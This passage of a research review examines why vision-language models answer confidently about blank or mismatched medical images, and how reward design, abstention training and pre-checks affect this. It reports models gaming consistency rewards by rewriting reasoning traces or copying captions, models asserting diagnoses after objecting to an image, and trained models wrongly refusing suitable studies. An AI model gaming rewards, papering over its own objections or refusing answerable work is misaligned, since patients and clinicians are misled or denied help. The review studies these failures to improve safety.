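| PuzzleVQA | 32.7% → 24.1% | 65.5% → 64.4% | 16.3% → 3.4% | 76.1% → 76.6% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.5% → 30.4% | 28.8% → 30.2% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 31.3% → 31.8% |

Across all four models, inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 comparisons and accuracy rose in 15, often by less than a point. The method worked best on the 7B models. For the smallest model (2B) on MathVision, inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8% and accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7%. Cao and colleagues suggest that incomplete traces limit how much the reward helps small models.

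Pushing harder for consistency lowered accuracy. When the researchers added the two rewards together, the 7B model's inconsistency fell to about 0.5% on MathVista and PuzzleVQA, but its accuracy dropped below that of ordinary RLVR on three of the five benchmarks. Replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini had a similar effect on CVBench, where inconsistency was 6.0% but accuracy was only 75.3%.

### When the reward is combined with altered data

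Zhao and colleagues tried a stricter rule that gave credit for a correct answer only if the trace agreed with it. This kept accuracy and consistency together during training, but the model became more likely to follow misleading text.

A separate experiment altered the training questions to try to make models more robust. Each spatial or counting question had a 40% chance of receiving one of four equally likely additions: a correct caption, a false caption, a correct opening to the reasoning trace or a false opening. This training helped models resist false captions, but consistency still drifted downwards.

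Combining the altered questions with the consistency reward made training unstable, and it often collapsed. In one example, the picture showed carrot sticks, but the caption called them celery sticks. The model trained only on altered questions wrote its own description of the scene and answered "carrot sticks". The model that also had the consistency reward copied the caption as its entire trace and answered "celery sticks".

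Zhao and colleagues suspect that correct captions and openings caused this. Copying one produces a trace that agrees with a correct answer and earns the full reward, so the model can learn to copy without learning to tell a true caption from a false one.

### Which side moves

A model can satisfy a consistency reward by changing either its answer to match its trace or its trace to match its answer. Cao's results suggest that most of the change was in the traces. The table divides all replies from the 7B model into four groups.

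| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA, ordinary RLVR | PuzzleVQA, CORA | MathVision, ordinary RLVR | MathVision, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | 62.6% | 73.6% | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Consistent but wrong | 21.0% | 22.7% | 30.2% | 53.8% |
| Inconsistent but correct | 12.9% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 3.6% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 29.8% |

On PuzzleVQA, 12.9% of the original replies had a correct answer that the trace did not support. If the model had learned to follow its traces, many of those answers should have become wrong. Accuracy rose slightly instead, so the model probably learned to write traces that supported the answers it would have given anyway. These figures are totals and do not track individual replies.

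Consistent replies became more common on MathVision, with the largest gain in replies that were consistent but wrong. The share of consistent replies with a correct answer hardly changed (23% before and 22% after), so consistency was no better a sign of a correct answer than before.

This matters when a model objects to an image, because it can satisfy a consistency reward by dropping the objection. Suppose a training set pairs a chest X-ray with the question "Is the liver normal?" The table applies the R1-Reward formula to four possible replies, assuming correct formatting. The last column shows the result if the keyed answer were "cannot tell".

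| Reply | Reward if the key is "normal" | Reward if the key is "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the image and declines | 0.5 | 2 |
| Concludes "cannot tell" but answers "normal" | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Objects, then concludes and answers "normal" | 2 | 0.5 |
| Never objects and answers "normal" | 2 | 0.5 |

When the answer key is "normal", the formula discourages an answer that openly contradicts the reasoning, but it gives full reward to a reply like the one in the liver case, where the model objected and then reasoned its way to "normal". Zhao's judge would also pass that reply, because its instructions allow the conclusion to change within the trace. Cao's classifier does not receive the image, so it could not be used to check whether an objection was justified.

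If the answer key is changed so that declining is the correct response to an unsuitable image, the model earns the full reward only by declining. What it learns about such images therefore depends mainly on whether the training data include any examples where declining is correct.

### Training on wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues built such data for a method called TIDE. They paired each of 3,000 training questions with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and one from a different domain. The target for the correct image was the usual answer. For the others, it was a sentence declining to answer because the image was blank or did not show the subject of the question. The researchers first adjusted how the model converts images into its input, then trained small sets of weights added to the language model.

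They applied the same recipe to ten models, using more than one random seed for three of them, which produced 15 trained versions. On 1,000 held-out questions, mirage rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The next table gives the average for four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
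| Mirages, wrong image from a different domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False abstention, correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, which a model often cannot recognise as wrong.

The trained models also declined some questions that had a suitable image (false abstention). The false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen runs, which differed only in random seed, and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. One version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of questions that had the correct image, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

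Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common unsuitable images are. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 images are unsuitable, divided equally among the three kinds. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would reduce mirages from about 22 to about 5 but raise wrongly declined questions from about 25 to about 141.

Developers can adjust the balance between false abstentions and mirages after training. For one seed, the researchers made the token that begins a refusal less likely. On a separate set of 500 questions, the false abstention rate fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

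TIDE's training targets contained no reasoning traces, so it trains a model to give the objection as its answer. The results do not show whether a model that reasons first would act on an objection in its trace.

### Which examples teach a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples to find out what caused the improvement. For these tests, they used 500 development questions and left out the first training stage.

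| Training examples | Mirages, black image | Mirages, same domain | Mirages, different domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and same-domain wrong | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Correct and different-domain wrong | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
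| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training the model to decline black images barely helped it decline wrong ones. Training it to decline unanswerable questions about a correct image did not carry over well either, so general practice in refusing is not enough. Training on wrong images from the same domain was more useful, because the model also learned to decline images from other domains.

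Choosing the wrong images at random from the training set worked about as well as selecting them carefully, with an overall mirage rate of 5.8% compared with 6.1%. Using the same refusal sentence for every kind of unsuitable image also made no clear difference.

The skill carried over to domains left out of training. When the researchers removed one domain at a time from the training data and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for models trained on all ten domains. Mirages remained most common in the chest X-ray domains. On MMStar, a general benchmark outside the training data, the full recipe reduced the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

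These tests still used black or swapped images. They did not separately cover images of the right patient taken with the wrong technique, such as a chest X-ray for a question about the liver. That case needs its own test because training on one kind of unsuitable image often failed to help with another.

### What the theorem covers

Ahmed and colleagues also prove a theorem about how to prevent a model from ignoring images. It concerns a loss that compares how probable the correct answer a is with the correct image v₀ and with several wrong ones. In simplified form, the loss for each question is

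−log [ p(a | q, v₀) / Σ p(a | q, vₖ) ]

where the sum covers the correct image and all the wrong ones. With five images in total, a model that ignores them gives the answer the same probability every time. The ratio is then 1/5 and the loss is log 5, the same as for guessing which image is correct. A model that uses the images can do better. The theorem says that if images carry any information about the answers, no model that ignores them can minimise the ordinary loss plus this one.

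TIDE does not use this loss. Its first stage instead compares an internal representation of the question with representations of five candidate images, and never uses the answer. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover the first-stage loss. They trained a model with the theorem's loss only as a diagnostic, and its mirage rate stayed close to the original.

The first stage alone did not reduce mirages either, and it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. Running it after the training on wrong images largely erased what the model had learned about declining those images, and the overall mirage rate was then 51% to 58%. Most of TIDE's success therefore comes from the examples that train the model to refuse.

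This makes sense because the theorem is about visual grounding, and a model can depend heavily on its images without having learned to decline when one is unsuitable. Training on the contrast between images rewards the model for linking the right image to the right answer, but gives it no example of what to say when the right image is missing.

### Adding a check without retraining the model

Another approach leaves the VLM unchanged and uses a separate system to decide whether to withhold its answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. Discarding answers when the match was poor gave a mirage rate of 6.0% and a false abstention rate of 25.8%, close to the results for a trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The trained model was more accurate on suitable images (45.4% against 38.4%), since a filter cannot improve the answers it keeps.

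Vardi and colleagues feed a similar matching signal into the VLM. They train one small layer to convert the signal into an extra input. The training data include both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, for which the target is "I cannot answer." They leave the VLM's original weights unchanged, and a classifier switches off the extra input when the prompt is not a question about an image. They chose this design because fine-tuning a whole model only on visual questions can harm its performance on other tasks.

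A system could also withhold answers when confidence is low. However, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, warn that training medical VLMs to report their confidence by rewarding well-judged estimates can interfere with learning the answers and push the stated confidence towards 0% or 100%. They instead freeze the model after RLVR and train small classifiers to estimate confidence from its activations just before the reply and after the answer.

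Xie and colleagues check that this estimate depends on the image by replacing it with a real one that has a different correct answer to the same question. They select cases where the model's answer goes from right to wrong and measure how often confidence falls. The question can still be answered from every replacement image, though, so the test does not show whether confidence would fall when a chest X-ray accompanies a question about the liver.

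## Evidence from clinical use and from people who read the output

Researchers who test VLMs swap images on purpose, but in clinics and homes unsuitable images arrive by accident. The harm there depends on which person or software reads the reply.

### How an unsuitable image reaches a model

In a hospital, the question usually comes from the patient's record and the scan from a separate image archive, and software has to match them. If the request is to assess a liver and the software retrieves last year's chest X-ray instead of this morning's ultrasound, the model receives a technically sound image that cannot be used to answer the question. Ahmed and colleagues call this a misrouted study, and consider it dangerous because the model's reply looks just like a reply to the right image.

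When an upload fails, the model receives a blank picture or none at all. In Asadi's tests, models often replied as if the missing scan were there, and sometimes gave a serious diagnosis.

Patients can also send unsuitable images. They may photograph a clinic's screen and capture one slice of a CT scan that has hundreds, or photograph a swollen wrist and ask whether it is broken. A screenshot may predate an operation or show another person's scan, and it often lacks the name or date that would reveal the mistake.

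### Recorded use and feared errors

According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults had asked AI about their health in the past year. In another survey, cited in Tanatarova's *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (2026), 29% used chatbots for health information at least monthly. People's reasons include making their own diagnoses and learning more about lab results, according to Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026).

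Doctors also use AI, mostly for paperwork and summaries. Over 80% of respondents to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used it professionally, double the share in 2023. Nearly half of respondents would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. All these figures cover AI use in general, and the share that involves image uploads is unknown.

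Tanatarova describes two lawsuits. In one, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. In the other, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy alleges that she died after following dangerous advice about her medication. In Tanatarova's account, neither case involves an image. Ahmed and colleagues mention misrouted studies and old screenshots as dangers, not as incidents that harmed a particular patient.

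Such errors would be hard to record. If a model calls a liver normal from a chest X-ray and the liver is in fact normal, nobody has a reason to investigate. But a radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* had noticed the underlying tendency, complaining that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

### Wrong advice without an explanation

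Wrong advice can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested BI-RADS category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

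Experience protected readers more in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant breast cases, but advanced residents were as accurate as before.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The errors lowered the average even though, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

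### Whether explanations help readers catch errors

The most relevant experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), used radiological images and a model's written reasoning. In it, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups received GPT-4's advice in different forms. The table shows how often the advice was right, how much it changed the radiologists' accuracy, and how often they adopted a wrong diagnosis that came with a wrong explanation.

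| Form of advice | Model correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Adopted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their comparison with the list supports this, but their comparison with the bare diagnosis does not, because radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses equally often with and without the reasoning. The step-by-step advice was also right more often, which explains part of its benefit. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

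In this experiment, fluent reasoning neither increased nor reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with an answer alone. The 30.4% comes from 23 radiologists and only four cases, so it is imprecise. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may write more persuasive reasoning.

Other forms of supporting evidence seem riskier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered written dermatology questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

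When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the original answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only eight of 23 (35%) if at least one did. These groups are small and depend on the physicians' own ratings, and a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it.

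Visual explanations are not a reliable safeguard either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Among the general public, explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with prepared AI answers. Participants agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers without an explanation and 82.8% of those with one. Explanations also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer (27.6%, against 65.3% without an explanation).

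### Whether a caveat reduces reliance

No readers in these experiments saw a reply in which the model objected to the image and then answered confidently. The closest evidence comes from self-contradictory explanations. In one of the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues used, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

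Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Some readers evidently noticed the contradiction, but most still accepted the answer. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so part of the difference may come from differences between the questions. Readers also needed no expert knowledge to detect these contradictions, whereas a patient who reads that an X-ray gives "no detailed view" of the liver may not realise that this undermines the verdict of "normal".

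A separate warning helped physicians in a randomised trial with 72 participants. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), they saw six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, both based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

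The result is encouraging, but these warnings differ from the one in the liver case. They came from outside the model that gave the advice, varied from case to case and stood out visually. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the traffic light.

Two other studies suggest that readers may ignore signs of a problem or even find them reassuring. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and specifications. Some participants could also see a separate assessment from each source. People followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time either way. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

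In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI system's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans. When they could see where the system was uncertain, they rated their trust in it higher (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5) and spent less time on each review (38.6 seconds against 45.2). The extra trust and speed may be reasonable if the uncertainty display directed them to the right places. But the result also raises the possibility that adding a caveat to a VLM's answer makes it seem more careful, and therefore more trustworthy.

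### When the reader never sees the caveat

A hedged answer can be useful to an expert reader. Radiologists qualify their own findings, and a report may note that the view is limited and then state that no abnormality is visible. A doctor who reads both statements knows how much weight to give the second. On this view, the model that called the liver normal had already given the expert the most important fact, that the film was a poor way to examine a liver.

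This defence works only if the rest of the reply stays within the limit. The liver reply went on to describe the organ's density, which the film could not show. A general caveat does not tell the reader which later details are unfounded. The defence also assumes that someone reads the trace. Software may store only the text between the answer markers, so "normal" would enter the record without the objection. Ahmed and colleagues add that the person or program checking a radiology report or a form field often has not seen the image that the model received.

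Standard tests have the same weakness. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without them. They told the models to give only the chosen option. GPT-5 answered 37.7% correctly, while guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o was more cautious and often refused to answer, so it scored 3.4%.

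The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Accuracy rose by five to eight points, whereas it should have fallen if the models had used the new option to decline. Guessing among four options instead of five would raise accuracy by five points, so the models probably ruled out "Unknown" and chose among the other four. Allowing a model to decline in its answer field is therefore not enough if it has not learned to do so.

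Training can make a model include the objection in its answer. Telling the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its mirage rate. Ahmed and colleagues trained a version to decline wrong images, and the same instruction raised that version's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

Objections can also be lost when several models discuss a case. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases in which AI agents discussed a medical question and combined their views. The final step left contradictions in the reasoning unaddressed in 5.48% of cases and suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11%. If only one agent noticed that the scan was unsuitable, its objection could be lost in the same way.

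### What declining would cost in 10,000 studies

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 studies to a VLM and 100 of them carry the wrong image. This 1% rate is an assumption. At the mirage rates in Ahmed's main test, the model would treat 45 to 88 of the wrong images as the right ones before it was trained to decline, and 3 to 18 afterwards. At the false abstention rates of the four trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained model would also decline about 350 to 2,475 of the 9,900 suitable studies.

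A hospital could not get both the fewest mirages and the fewest declined suitable studies from a single version. The four Qwen versions would leave about 6 to 14 mirages. One InternVL3-8B version would leave only three, but it would decline about 4,390 suitable studies.

The kind of wrong image matters just as much. On average, the trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B would decline about 1,208 more suitable studies than the original. The table shows what the hospital would gain in return, depending on which kind the 100 wrong images are.

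| The 100 wrong images | Mirages before training | Mirages after training | Extra suitable studies declined per mirage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blank | 73.9 | 0.4 | 16 |
| All from a different domain | 23.7 | 3.5 | 60 |
| All from the same domain | 37.5 | 24.4 | 92 |
| Equal numbers of each | 45.0 | 9.4 | 34 |

If most wrong images in a hospital are scans of the expected type but from another patient, training would prevent only about 13 mirages per 10,000 studies, and the model would decline 92 studies for each mirage prevented.

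Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after the model declines. If a radiologist reads every study anyway, a false abstention loses only the model's help with that case, and accepting 92 of them to avoid one false "normal" may be reasonable. If the model's answers are meant to replace some of that reading, having to read 1,208 extra studies is a serious burden.

Some radiologists already find false alarms from other AI tools tiresome. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 users, about a third agreed that the extra time they spent on false alerts outweighed the system's benefits.

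All these rates come from a mixed test that included scanned documents and video frames, and its judge tended to overcount mirages. Image quality could also affect the rates. When the researchers blurred suitable images, a trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined up to 74.8% of them, compared with 22.2% of the clear ones. Some of those refusals may have been right, but a hospital with many poor-quality images should expect more refusals than the table implies.

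### Checks before the image reaches the model

Simple software can catch some wrong images with less computation than the model needs. Hospital scanners save images in a standard format called DICOM, whose header includes the patient's identifier and a code for the modality. A program can compare these with the request before calling the model.

| What went wrong | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|
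| Retrieved a study of the wrong modality | Compare the modality code with the types of scan that suit the question |
| Retrieved another patient's study | Compare the patient identifier with the request |
| Upload failed | Confirm that a file arrived and that its pixels are not all alike |
| Patient sent a photograph or screenshot | No header to check, so a person or a model must examine the picture |

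A header check would have stopped the chest X-ray in the liver case if the software had a rule that plain X-rays are unsuitable for assessing whether a liver is normal. The ACR's appropriateness criteria could be a starting point for such rules, although they rate which test to order, not what an existing image can show. The check rejects a suitable study only if the header, the request or the rule is wrong, but it cannot determine whether a scan of the right type shows the detail needed.

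Checks that compare the picture with the question also work on photographs, but they make more mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues ran SigLIP, the image-text matching model, before each of their untrained VLMs. At a strict setting, mirage rates fell to 5.6–8.3%, but false abstention was 24.9–34.7%. In the 10,000-study example, these rates would leave about 6 to 8 mirages and turn away roughly 2,500 to 3,400 suitable studies.

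The quick checks should therefore come first. But once they have removed blank files and obvious mismatches, most of the remaining wrong images will be the kinds that models are worst at recognising, so training the model to decline will prevent fewer errors for the same number of false abstentions.

### Legal and professional expectations

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses parts of this problem. It requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to ensure that the input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose. A hospital that let misrouted scans reach such a system could fail to meet that requirement. The Act also requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them.

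In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a VLM intended to read scans for clinicians cannot qualify just by showing its reasoning.

Doctors put more weight on evidence that a system works. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of respondents considered validation of safety and efficacy important for bringing AI into their practice. Validating a VLM that reads scans would require unsuitable images, because a test with only suitable ones cannot show whether the model declines when it should.
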